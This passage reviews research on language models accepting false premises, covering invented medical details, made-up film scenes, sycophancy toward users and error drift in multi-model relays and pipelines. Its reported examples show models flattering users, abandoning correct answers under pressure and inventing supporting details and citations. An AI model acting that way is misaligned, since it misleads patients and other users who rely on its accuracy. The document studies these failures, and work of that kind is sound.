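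Machines show some signs of a similar drift. Derex and colleagues note that language models summarising the same stories show many of the preferences found in human chains. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* reports that loops of image and language models settle on generic pictures, and compares this with Bartlett's results. This fits the theory, but a chain would also end in generic pictures if its members only lost unusual details at every step. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to estimate the models' expectations before the chain begins, then check whether chains that start from very different pictures end in the proportions of pictures that those expectations predict.

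## How a single model answers a false premise

A single language model can invent support for a falsehood on its own. In several experiments, researchers gave a model one false detail and the model replied with an explanation of it, adding to the original error. How often this happens varies widely between models. It also depends on the kind of falsehood and on whether the prompt asks the model to check the detail or to work with it.

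### Invented details in patient cases

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 descriptions of imaginary patients, each containing one invented medical detail. The detail was a laboratory test, a sign found in an examination or scan, or a disease. Each case had a short and a long version with the same medical content, and physicians checked the cases. The models gave 5,400 answers in total.

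Without a warning, the models accepted the invented detail in 50 to 82 per cent of cases. At default settings, GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 53 per cent. The highest rate came from a distilled DeepSeek model, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. The models accepted the detail slightly more often in the short versions than in the long ones.

Some of the answers included details that could not have come from the case. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* (2025) quotes one that described Casper-Lew Syndrome, which does not exist, as "a rare neurological condition" that causes fever, headaches and a stiff neck. Another described Helkand Disease, also fictitious, as "a rare genetic disorder characterized by intestinal malabsorption and diarrhea". The researchers invented only the names, and the model elaborated by adding definitions. If the patient in the case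 had a fever and a stiff neck, the model may have taken those symptoms from the case, but it would still have invented the claim that the syndrome causes them. A second model given such an answer would receive text that looks like a textbook entry.

The published percentages give only an upper limit on how often models elaborated on the invented detail. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) explains that an answer counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. An answer that only recommended repeating an invented test would therefore count the same as one that explained how the test works.

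The successes also varied, since an answer passed if it expressed doubt, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or never mentioned it. In a chain, an answer that never mentions the invented disease keeps it out of the text that the next model receives, while an answer that flags it passes the name on with a caution attached, which is the situation that Liu worries about.

### The effect of a warning

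Omar and colleagues repeated the test with a short warning in the prompt, and later ran a similar test on GPT-5 (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). *New Model, Old Risks?*, the paper on the GPT-5 test, counted answers that "adopted or elaborated on" the invention, so its figure also combines adoption with elaboration.

| Model | Went along with the invention | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
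| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 8% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the warning and much better with it. This suggests that GPT-5 could recognise most of the inventions but usually did not do so unless warned. The warning may instead have made it reject real and invented diseases alike. A test that mixed real but rare diseases with the invented ones would show which explanation is right.

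The warning seems to help weaker models less. On average, the five models other than GPT-4o went along with the invention about 69 per cent of the time without the warning and about 48 per cent with it.

It is also unclear which part of the warning was effective. It included a reminder that the information might be inaccurate, but according to the researchers quoted by HealthDay, it also included instructions to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty instead of speculating. The reminder should help a model notice a false premise. The instruction not to speculate could reduce invented detail even if the model still accepted the premise. The difference matters in a chain, because a model that adds nothing can still pass the premise on.

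Omar and colleagues also lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. Lowering the temperature made no significant difference, so the inventions did not come mainly from random word choices, and going along with the false detail was often the model's most probable response.

These results are some evidence that instructions cause models to invent supporting detail, since a different instruction cut the rate by a third. But the average rate with the warning was still 44 per cent, so either the request to interpret the patient's findings was not the only cause or the warning was too weak to cancel its effect.

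### Film scenes that never happened

Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Georgia Tech, designed an experiment that shows whether a model that accepts a falsehood would have recognised it if asked, which the patient cases do not show. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* gives the example of a conversation with GPT about the film *Good Will Hunting*. After some questions about characters and favourite scenes, the user asked about the scene with the Hitler reference. The film has no such scene, but GPT described one.

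The researchers asked twelve models the same question about each of 1,000 popular films, then insisted that they meant the scene with an explicit reference to Hitler. On average, the models said there was such a scene in 41 per cent of the films when first asked and in 53 per cent after the researchers insisted. The researchers estimate that fewer than 12 per cent of the films mention Hitler at all. Insisting therefore led a model to agree in about a fifth of the cases where it had not agreed at first.

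For the main experiment, the researchers asked each of five models to write two true and two false statements about every film. They then showed the models the statements without the labels and asked whether each was true or false, with "I don't know" as a third option. Finally, a user told each model about two favourite scenes, which were those described in the false statements that model had written. One of the researchers, writing in Stuff (2026), gives "For me, I really love the scene where …" as an example of the wording. Another model judged whether each reply agreed that the scene was in the film.

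| Model | Correct when checking its own statements | Agreed with its own false scenes | Confirmed a Hitler reference (first question, then after insisting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 93% | Very few | 8%, 9% |
| Grok 4 | 97% | 11% | 34%, 39% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 13% | 46%, 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 59% | 50%, 56% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 92% | 65% | 59%, 77% |

DeepSeek correctly judged 92 per cent of its own statements, excluding those it answered with "I don't know". Even if all its mistakes were about false statements, it would have misjudged only about 17 per cent of the false ones. Yet it agreed with 65 per cent of them when a user claimed to love the scene. Dutta and colleagues report that most of the statements that models wrongly affirmed were ones the same model had written as false and then judged false.

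The replies often went beyond agreement. One user praised a made-up scene from *The Shawshank Redemption* in which the prisoner Red tries to escape in a laundry truck and ends up in solitary confinement. DeepSeek called the scene "gut-wrenching" and explained what it showed about the film. Gemini congratulated another user on choosing an invented scene from the Indian film *3 Idiots* and said that it gave the audience a satisfying resolution. When told that the police recapture the hero of *The Shawshank Redemption*, GPT replied that there is no such scene and described the real ending. The published rates count agreement and, like the medical rates, do not measure elaboration.

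Some of the "false" statements may have been true by accident, because the researchers had no independent record of what happens in most of the films. A model that later agreed with one of these would have been right. This can hardly explain a rate of 65 per cent, because the models often agreed with one another about which statements were false. A low rate can also reflect a general reluctance to agree rather than good judgement, and this may account for part of Claude Opus 4's resistance. It confirmed a Hitler reference in 9 per cent of the films, which is fewer than the estimated number that contain one, so it must have missed or denied some real references.

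### Asking a model to check

Models did well in the film experiment when the prompt asked them to judge a statement. A much larger medical study found that this does not always work. HealthManagement's *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the study, which Omar, Sorin and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. They used real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, 140 health rumours from public forums, and a set of simulated cases. The basic prompt asked models to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information. They still accepted the false content in nearly a third of these prompts, and in almost half of those that used discharge notes. (HealthManagement and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) both say that the study covered 20 models, while the announcement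 from the researchers' own institution says nine.)

That announcement, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives the example of a note in which patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus were told to drink cold milk. Several models accepted this as ordinary advice. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concludes that the way a claim is written affects these models' responses more than whether it is correct.

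The difference between discharge notes and forum posts is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the two sets contained different claims. Widely shared rumours have often been debunked in public, and a model may have learned from the debunkings. No such debunkings exist for a recommendation that a physician made up for an experiment. Isolating the effect of style would require putting the same claim into both kinds of text.

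The researchers also presented each claim again with ten kinds of faulty argument. Models were more likely to accept a claim when it came with an appeal to authority or a slippery slope, the argument that one step will lead to a series of ever worse ones. Most of the other arguments made acceptance less likely or left it roughly unchanged. An appeal to popularity cut the acceptance rate to about one in eight, perhaps because phrases like "everyone knows this works" often appear in misinformation in the models' training data.

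The effect of authority could matter in a chain, because a report written by a model is usually fluent and formal, more like a discharge note than a forum post. If formal style is part of what makes models accept a claim, later models would be more likely to accept a false premise once the first model had written it up, even if the report added no evidence.

### Why models go along with a false premise

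The question "Why did Aldry Bridge close in 2018?" assumes that the bridge closed that year, an assumption linguists call a presupposition. Most people who ask such questions have their basic facts right, so the usual reply gives a reason. One explanation for why a model answers a false premise is that it has learned this pattern and so tends to give a reason too.

The film experiment fits this explanation, since models were far better at judging a statement than at objecting to it when it came up in passing. But the user had also called the scene a favourite, so models might have agreed to please them. The patient cases are better evidence for presupposition, because nobody expressed an opinion about Casper-Lew Syndrome. It was just part of the description, and most models accepted it.

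The second explanation is that models tend to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. After learning to predict text, most chatbots go through further training that makes highly rated answers more likely. If the people rating the answers prefer ones that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to false premises, using the brand and generic names of common drugs. For example, a request for a note telling patients to avoid Tylenol and take acetaminophen instead makes no sense, because they are the same drug. Models did not reliably resist such requests, even when they had the knowledge needed to identify the flaw. Danielle Bitterman, one of the researchers, says in Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* that general-purpose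 models tend to put helpfulness ahead of critical thinking.

Models also give up correct answers when a user contradicts them. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* reviews a test called EchoBench, in which a confident user asked models to confirm a wrong answer about a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 46 per cent of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59 per cent. Models gave in most often when the user posed as a senior physician. Some models built for medicine gave in more than 95 per cent of the time, partly because they failed to follow instructions at all.

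These experiments show that models agree too readily, but not that training on ratings is the cause. The film results provide indirect evidence about the cause. Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek were about equally accurate when checking statements from all five models, at 91 to 92 per cent, so they knew roughly the same amount about the films. Yet Grok agreed with its own false scenes 11 per cent of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek agreed with theirs about 60 per cent of the time. A lack of knowledge cannot explain this gap, so the most likely reason is a difference in how the companies trained their models to behave in conversation.

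The distinction matters for chains because a model in a chain often receives only a document, with no user to please. If sycophancy were the whole explanation, false premises should do much less harm in a chain than in a chat. The patient cases and discharge notes suggest otherwise, because models accepted the falsehoods in them without any sign that anyone wanted them to.

The third explanation is that a model may invent support for an answer it has already begun. Suppose someone asks whether 9,677 is a prime number and the model begins with "No". The number is prime, but a reader now expects a factor, so the model may continue "because it equals 13 × 745", which is in fact 9,685. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often justified a wrong answer with a further false claim. When asked about these mistakes separately,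 ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of them and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent.

A false premise could set off the same process. Once a model begins its reply with "Yes, that scene is one of the most powerful in the film", it has to generate something about the scene. According to *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, one bad word choice can affect all the words after it and quickly make an error worse, unless the model can backtrack.

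Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to reconsider. If snowballing were the main problem, these models should reject more false premises, but they did not always do so in the test with the Hitler question. DeepSeek's Reasoner, which works this way, confirmed a reference for 59 per cent of films after the first question, compared with 45 per cent for the company's ordinary chat model. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that a chance to reconsider does not help much if the model does not question the premise.

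Snowballing is at least easy to interrupt. The next model in a chain did not give the first answer, so it may detect the error more easily, as GPT-4 did when it checked its own claims afresh. This supports the view that chains correct errors, but only where the next model's task gives it a reason to check. A model asked to summarise the answer or build on it is more like the film fan's chatbot than a checker.

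### Known facts and invented ones

GPT-5 took part in both the film tests and the medical one. It agreed with 13 per cent of its own false plot events, but confirmed a Hitler reference in 46 per cent of films at the first question and went along with 65 per cent of the invented medical details. The prompts differed, so this is only a rough comparison, but a plausible explanation is that a false plot event usually contradicts something the model has learned. For example, the police cannot have recaptured the hero of *The Shawshank Redemption*, because he ends up free in Mexico. An invented disease doesn't contradict anything, so the only clue is that its name is unfamiliar to the model, and many real but obscure things have names that are unfamiliar or nearly so.

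Fame seems to help in other ways too. Dutta and colleagues found that the five models agreed with one another most about Hollywood films, less about films from elsewhere and least about Bollywood films. Claude resisted false scenes from novels even better than those from films, and they suggest this is because the novels came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library that developers often use for training. But Gemini and DeepSeek agreed with about as many false plot events as Hitler references, even though they could usually tell that the plot events were false.

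Aldry Bridge would be a hard case for any model, because nothing in the model's training text gives the true closing date. Training text also lacks much of what companies put through pipelines, such as internal sales figures or meeting notes. Models will probably reject false premises about this kind of material less often than tests on famous facts suggest.

Larger models also tend to accept false premises less often. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) accepted false medical content more than 45 per cent of the time on average. Those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25 per cent. There were exceptions, and a medium-sized model did best of all. A developer who uses a small model for one step of a chain to save money may make that step more likely to accept a false premise.

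In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in May and June 2026. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a nonexistent type of brace or study. Unlike Omar and colleagues, Allaf and Ozcan looked specifically for elaboration. They counted an answer to one of these 45 questions as describing a fabricated device, treatment or discovery if it was at least 500 characters long and contained no hedge.

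Counting the devices alone, at least 98 of the 225 answers to questions with an invented element (about 44 per cent) were long and showed no doubt. Of these studies, this one comes closest to counting elaboration after one step, but length and confidence are only a rough substitute for reading what an answer adds. A long, firm correction might be counted as an elaboration if it contained no phrase from the list used to detect hedges automatically.

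In the same study, Allaf and Ozcan searched two large databases for the works that the models cited. Their totals imply that at least 195 of the 275 answers to ordinary questions, those without a false premise, had at least one citation that the search did not confirm. Some of these works may exist, since the databases do not cover every book or guideline. But if models often cite doubtful sources for true claims, an invented study in a chain need not be a response to the false premise. To show that the false premise caused the invention, a researcher would have to run the same chain with a true premise and compare the citations.

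Developers have since released stronger models than all the models tested, but the problem may not have shrunk in proportion. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o in the medical test when it had no warning. In the film test, the oldest OpenAI and Gemini models resisted the Hitler question better than the newer ones from the same companies.

Newer models may also make the same mistakes as one another. When Allaf and Ozcan counted only errors that could change a patient's treatment, the five models had similar error rates, between 10 and 16 per cent, and tended to fail on the same questions. Their scoring rules exaggerate this overlap, because most questions could hardly produce such an error. But if different models do accept the same invented premises, mixing models from several companies will correct fewer of them than Jamshidi and colleagues hope.

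## What models add and lose when they retell a text

Models in a relay only have to pass a text on, so any detail they add is unrequested. In most experiments, the text became shorter or stayed much the same. In some, models added causes and events that were not in the original, mainly when the models were small and the chain was long. Evidence on additions is limited because researchers have usually measured how many original facts survive or how similar the last text is to the first.

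### People and ChatGPT retell the same stories

In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) used 116 stories of roughly 120 to 160 words, written by online participants. Three other people retold each story, one after another. Each read the previous version, then moved to a new page and retold it in their own words, knowing that someone else would pass it on. The researchers then gave the same stories and instructions to an early version of ChatGPT, from about 2023, using different accounts for the retellings so that the model could not see earlier versions.

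ChatGPT cut each story sharply at the first retelling and changed little after that. People shortened the stories more gradually and kept rewriting them. At every retelling, 55 to 60 per cent of the concepts in their versions were new. (The researchers counted concepts with WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning.)

That percentage includes new concepts used for old facts, such as "unwell" where the previous version mentioned "health issues", so it is not a rate of invention. But some changes were real additions. One story describes a lonely old man whose wife is often away looking after a grandchild. He likes to talk politics with his neighbours, who are not interested. The first person to retell it wrote a muddled sentence about the couple and "political views". The second wrote that husband and wife held different political beliefs and argued so much that she preferred to be with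 her grandson. The third kept the quarrel, though Breithaupt and colleagues credit the third person with inventing it.

The quarrel is an elaboration, like the rust in the story of Aldry Bridge. It appeared just after an earlier reteller had garbled the text, and Allport and Postman found that the urge to explain is strongest at that point.

ChatGPT invented no quarrel in its three versions of this story. The text shrank from almost 150 words to about 50 at the first step and stayed near that length. In all three versions, the neighbours decline to talk because of work, but in the original, work is a polite excuse. By leaving out the neighbours' lack of interest, ChatGPT turned the excuse into a reason. A model can therefore create a false statement just by dropping something, and this would barely affect a count of new concepts.

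The comparison favours ChatGPT in one respect, because only the people had to write from memory. Some of their inventions may have filled gaps in their memory. ChatGPT also used negations such as "not" less often than people did (0.47 per cent of words, against 1.01 per cent). This could matter for false premises, since a correction like "the bridge did not close in 2018" depends on a negation, but Breithaupt and colleagues did not test whether ChatGPT drops the "not" from corrections.

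### A message that grew

Xuan Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, modelled an experiment on Allport and Postman's rumour chains. Fifteen copies of a model passed along a story, typically about fifty words long. The researchers prompted each copy to pass it on "in your own words as accurately as possible". They used ten stories and ran each one ten times, with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 current in early 2024.

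Researchers who had language models retell stories expected the stories to shrink, as they do when people retell them, but concluded that models "tend to expand" a message. Their length score, on which negative numbers mean the text grew, was −97 for GPT-3.5 and −92 for GPT-4. The paper does not make clear whether −97 means that messages nearly doubled in length or that 97 per cent of them became longer.

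Longer messages do not necessarily contain more claims. A model can turn "he was sad" into "he felt a deep sense of sadness" without adding a fact. Human judges decided that 45.5 per cent of GPT-3.5's messages no longer conveyed the same information as the original, compared with 9.5 per cent of GPT-4's. This suggests that much of the growth in GPT-4's messages was padding. However, the judges could only choose between "same" and "different", and may have let small additions pass.

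The instruction to be accurate may have held back larger changes. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports a rerun of this experiment with a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 under three conditions. One prompt kept the words "as accurately as possible", one only asked the model to relay the message, and one told it to be as inaccurate as possible. Each condition had 100 chains, five for each of twenty texts.

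Without the accuracy instruction, the messages drifted from the original faster. Their similarity to it, on a scale where 1 means essentially the same, fell by an extra 0.011 per retelling. Over fifteen retellings, that adds up to a noticeable but moderate gap of about 0.16.

The critics also found no significant difference between the neutral chains and the deliberately inaccurate ones. They conclude that the high fidelity in the original experiment came from its prompt. The result is too imprecise to show that the two conditions were equivalent, since the estimated difference was 0.044 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.079). The rerun also left out GPT-4, whose messages had changed much less in the original experiment. Because the critics measured only similarity, they could not tell whether the neutral chains lost more, invented more or did both.

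### Why a similarity score cannot tell loss from invention

To compare two texts, a similarity program turns each into a list of numbers and measures the angle between the lists. A simplified version shows the problem. Suppose the numbers only record which claims a text contains, with 1 for each claim that is present and 0 for each that is absent. The similarity is then

shared claims / √(claims in the original × claims in the retelling)

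Suppose an account of Aldry Bridge makes six claims, and three models retell it in different ways.

| What the model does | Original claims kept | Claims added | Similarity | Share of the original kept | Share of the retelling found in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops two claims | 4 | 0 | 0.82 | 67% | 100% |
| Keeps everything and invents three | 6 | 3 | 0.82 | 100% | 67% |
| Swaps one claim for an invention | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 83% | 83% |

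The first retelling is incomplete but contains no inventions. The second contains three inventions and gets the same score, while the third contains one and scores slightly higher than both. Recall and precision, in the last two columns, distinguish the three cases. Both rumour-chain experiments used SimCSE, a program that learns its numbers from text and does not list claims. Its scores would therefore differ from these, but it also reduces every kind of change to a single number.

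Liu and colleagues counted a message as distorted if its similarity to the original fell below 0.74. By that rule GPT-4 distorted no messages, but human judges thought 9.5 per cent of its messages conveyed different information. For GPT-3.5 the error went the other way. The rule flagged 76 per cent of messages, while the judges flagged 45.5 per cent.

How much a text seems to change also depends on which two versions a researcher compares, because small changes at each step can add up to a large one. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) compares each text with the one just before it. In its examples, repeated translation between English and French soon settled down or alternated between nearly identical versions, while some chains of rephrasing kept drifting. In the loops of image and language models described in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge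 to generic visual motifs*, the distance between successive descriptions (one minus their similarity) settled between about 0.13 and 0.22, while the distance from the starting text reached about 0.85.

### A hundred rounds of translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back a hundred times. They measured similarity and also used the score of Min and colleagues, for which a judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked each claim in the returned text against the original. This score corresponds to the last column of the table.

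In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, repeatedly translated a text into Thai and back. In the original text, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds, a bus had been fined $50,000 in the text, and passing cars had swerved off the road. After fifty, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and the rock that hit it had caused an explosion. After a hundred, a small car had replaced the bus, but the text still included the explosion.

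Repeated translation can produce new detail even when, as here, the prompt asks only for a translation that preserves the meaning. Most of the changes were substitutions, such as a bus for a lorry. But the explosion was a new event, and it appeared at both of the later points that the researchers published.

Four conditions affected how quickly texts changed:

- **Language.** On news articles, the average decline in supported claims was roughly five times as steep through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less Thai in training.
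- **Length and complexity of the chain.** When chains mixed French and Thai, sometimes with two further languages or a third model, the original supported only 5 to 8 per cent of claims after ten rounds. By round one hundred the figure was 4 per cent, so most of the damage came early.
- **Temperature.** With the temperature close to zero, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. At a temperature of 1 it kept falling.
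- **Prompt.** A strict prompt that forbade the model to add, omit or modify any detail preserved more than a bare request to translate.

The score counts both alterations and elaborations, such as the explosion, as unsupported. Once a model has changed the lorry to a bus, every claim about the bus counts as unsupported. A score of 4 per cent therefore does not mean that models invented the other 96 per cent from nothing.

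An article about football shows how small a damaging alteration can be. It reported that the English and Irish football associations were fined after people booed their national anthems. At a temperature near zero, that account survived a hundred rounds of translation through French. At 0.75, the final text kept the same organisations, anthems and match, but said that the anthems themselves, rather than the booing, "were deemed offensive". At 1, the final text mentioned only "incidents" before the match, which is vague but not false.

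Combining models did not reliably correct such errors. French chains that combined Llama and Mistral 7B did slightly worse than chains using either model alone. The combined Thai chains did better than Mistral's but worse than Llama's. These results are weak support for the idea that mixing models corrects mistakes, although the models had no instructions to look for mistakes and no access to the original text.

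### A wrong name in newer relays

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that decay is avoidable. Zeng wrote short work instructions containing twelve made-up facts, such as a deadline or the name of the person in charge. Six models in a row had to reissue the complete instructions, each seeing only the previous version. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, which Zeng ran in June 2026, at least 97 per cent of the facts survived all six steps. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model from 2024, 61 to 82 per cent survived, depending on the message format.

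Zeng then tested whether the small model would pass on a falsehood. After the third step in its chains, a program replaced the name of the person in charge with a wrong one. Three steps later, the wrong name was still present in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, again depending on the format. In matching chains without the error, the right name survived in 86 to 100 per cent. The model therefore kept the false name about as reliably as the true one. It could not have corrected the error, because nothing else in the instructions showed who was in charge. Later models would have the same problem with the false closing date of Aldry Bridge.

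The wrong name caused no detectable loss of the other eleven facts, but for messages in ordinary prose, the results cannot rule out a loss of up to 13 percentage points. The test could not detect added details because Zeng asked only about the original twelve facts. If a model had added that the wrong person "led last year's project", the score would not have changed. Zeng also chose a fact on which no other fact depended, so the experiment provides little evidence about false dates that later models might use in calculations.

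Stronger models still lose information when they condense it repeatedly. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes chains of models that had to work out how a simulated world behaved and leave notes for their successors. All six models lost knowledge at the handoffs. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and it disappeared when models wrote each summary from the original record. The researchers graded the notes against known facts, which could also reveal invented statements.

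### What survives when a text shrinks

Ghafouri and Ferrara sent a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, and repeated this 100 times. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details they had marked in the article remained. Most of the losses came in the first twenty steps, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Despite these losses, the final text's similarity to the original was about 0.78, above the threshold Liu and colleagues used for distortion.

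The city's name survived in every chain, but about a third of the dates and fewer than a quarter of the percentages did. A false location would probably last longer than a false date in chains like these.

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the models deleted information without replacing it. The text became shorter, which supports this conclusion for most of the missing details, but neither their count nor Allport and Postman's curve would show an invented detail.

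In another of their experiments, a relay added material while losing much of the original. The source text described three views about how organisations should handle personal data and recommended none of them. After a hundred steps, fewer than one of the three views remained on average, and words that direct the reader, such as "ensure" and "prioritize", had risen from 1.1 to 3.1 per cent of the text. The final versions contained an average of about one numbered or bulleted list, although the source had none. The models had added advice and structure rather than evidence, though their only instruction was to share the important parts. In follow-up experiments, people found texts that had passed through these relays more credible and polished than the originals, even though they remembered fewer facts from them.

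A detail's content may also affect whether it survives retelling. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), whose work Breithaupt and colleagues summarise, found that ChatGPT, like people, favoured information that was negative, social, related to threats or consistent with stereotypes. A false claim that someone is dangerous might therefore outlast a dull correction. Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured how much of the original information remained. Breithaupt and colleagues also looked for new concepts, and suggest that both people and models may keep social and negative details while adding others around them.

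### Why the results differ

The wording of the task explains part of the disagreement. "Share the important parts" invites a model to shorten the text, whereas an instruction to reissue the complete text does not. The rerun of the rumour chain, the translation tests and Zeng's relay each varied the wording while keeping the model the same, and in all three a stricter instruction preserved more. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez et al., 2024) compared chains that rephrased a text, continued it or took inspiration from it, and found that more open-ended instructions pulled texts more strongly towards common end points. But it tracked toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, none of which shows whether a claim is new.

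Starting length may matter too. The stories that grew began at around 50 words. The news article that began at 195 words ended near 50, as did ChatGPT's version of the story about the lonely man. Models may drift towards a typical length for a message, much as Griffiths and Kalish's learners drift towards what they expect, but the instructions and models differed, so this could be a coincidence. Giving the same model short and long versions of one story, with the same instruction, would test this.

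Stronger models make fewer garbling errors. GPT-4 changed far fewer messages than GPT-3.5, and DeepSeek kept nearly everything that Qwen lost. The invented explosion came from a model with eight billion parameters, so it is poor evidence about the best models of late 2026. But a strong model can still cut a text when the prompt invites it to, as Gemini's shrinking articles show. Strength also does not by itself lead a model to drop a false detail that looks like all the others.

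The remaining difference is in what researchers counted. Even in Cao and Dou's chains, the share of unsupported claims could have grown partly because models dropped supported ones. A better test would sort the new claims at each step into altered details, elaborations and fabricated corroboration. In the examples from these relays, people and models invented a quarrel, an explosion and some advice, but no study, witness or second source, and nothing like Aldry Bridge's engineering report. This may be because nobody had asked these models to explain or justify anything.

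## What happens to an error in a pipeline of specialised models

Unlike models in a relay, models in a pipeline must change the text, so a false premise can take a new form at every step. Singh and Pawar planted errors in a pipeline and found that the errors became harder to detect. Jamshidi and colleagues had models revise one another's answers and found that errors diminished. Both findings depend heavily on what the researchers counted.

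### 346 false figures

Singh and Pawar started from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about real company filings with known answers. They dropped ten that produced no usable numbers and had a model rewrite the other 140 as longer analytical tasks. GPT-4o-mini filled the roles of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer, and the writer's narrative was 300 to 500 words long.

Before the analyst received the researcher's text, a program altered two or three numbers per question, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15 to 40 per cent, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The GPT-4o judge then examined the text of every step, relying on plausibility alone. The reference checker, a separate program, also examined every step, matching the numbers against the reference answers, passages from the filings and the researcher's unaltered text.

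The last column of the table comes from a later experiment, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash played the four roles and nobody checked anything.

| Text of the | Found by GPT-4o judge | Found by reference checker | Found by either | False figure still present (Gemini pipeline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% | 92.2% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
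| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% | 60.7% |

Detection fell most when the analyst turned raw figures into changes and ratios, and fell again when the writer turned those into prose. The reviewer made little difference.

The results for individual errors are more mixed. For 244 of the 346 errors, at least one checker found the error at every step. Another 68, about a fifth, behaved as Singh and Pawar's theory predicts. A checker found them early on, but neither checker found them again once the analyst or the writer had worked on them. About 30 were found again after both checkers had missed them, so the change is not always irreversible, although the theory assumes it is.

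A better judge catches more errors, but still misses some. Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's altered text to four other models, which found between 51 per cent (Llama 3 70B) and 87 per cent (Qwen3.5-397B) of the errors. The models usually caught altered percentages, which often looked absurd, but missed more of the altered dollar amounts. Singh and Pawar call this limit a structural ceiling, because a judge without the filings can only assess whether a number is plausible. But they do not report how often the judges flagged correct figures, and a judge that flagged everything would score 100 per cent. A model that had memorised a company's accounts during training could also exceed this ceiling.

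### The Boeing sentence, part by part

In Singh and Pawar's Boeing example, a false cost of $71.2 billion replaces the true $63.1 billion. A reader could check different parts of the final report in different ways.

| Part of the report | What it is | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Costs were $71.2 billion | Survival of the false figure | The filing |
| Costs rose by 8.3 per cent | Derived error | The figures for two years, and a calculation |
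| Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" | Derived error, now in words | The same figures, once the reader realises that the phrase depends on them |
| The rise reflected supply chain disruptions | Elaboration | Evidence about why costs changed |

A rise of 8.3 per cent to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure is right, Boeing's true costs fell by 4 per cent, and the writer explained an increase that never happened. Singh and Pawar do not give the earlier figure, so this is only a possibility. The false figure is also 12.8 per cent above the true one, which is less than the smallest shift their program was supposed to make. The example is therefore best read as an illustration.

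It is also unclear whether the false figure caused the writer to mention supply chains. A model writing about an aircraft maker might mention them whatever the costs were.

The reviewer approves the report as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning". The approval contains no invented source, so it isn't fabricated corroboration, but a reader who doesn't know that the reviewer saw only the report might take it as independent confirmation.

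The checkers counted only the planted numbers, so the experiment does not show how often the writer invented a cause. Singh and Pawar's "snowball" therefore differs from the one Zhang and colleagues described earlier. Singh and Pawar measured how hard an existing error was to find, while Zhang and colleagues observed chatbots defending wrong answers with further false claims.

### Hidden or gone

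Neither checker found 82 of the planted errors (23.7 per cent) in the final reports. Singh and Pawar describe these as errors that survived undetected, but the checkers would also have failed to find any planted figure that was no longer in the reports.

In the Gemini pipeline without checks, where no model was warned that something was wrong, about 39 per cent of the false figures were missing from the final report. Most disappeared at the writer's step, probably because a short narrative has no room for every number. A few could never be counted, because the number's format in the text differed from that in the log.

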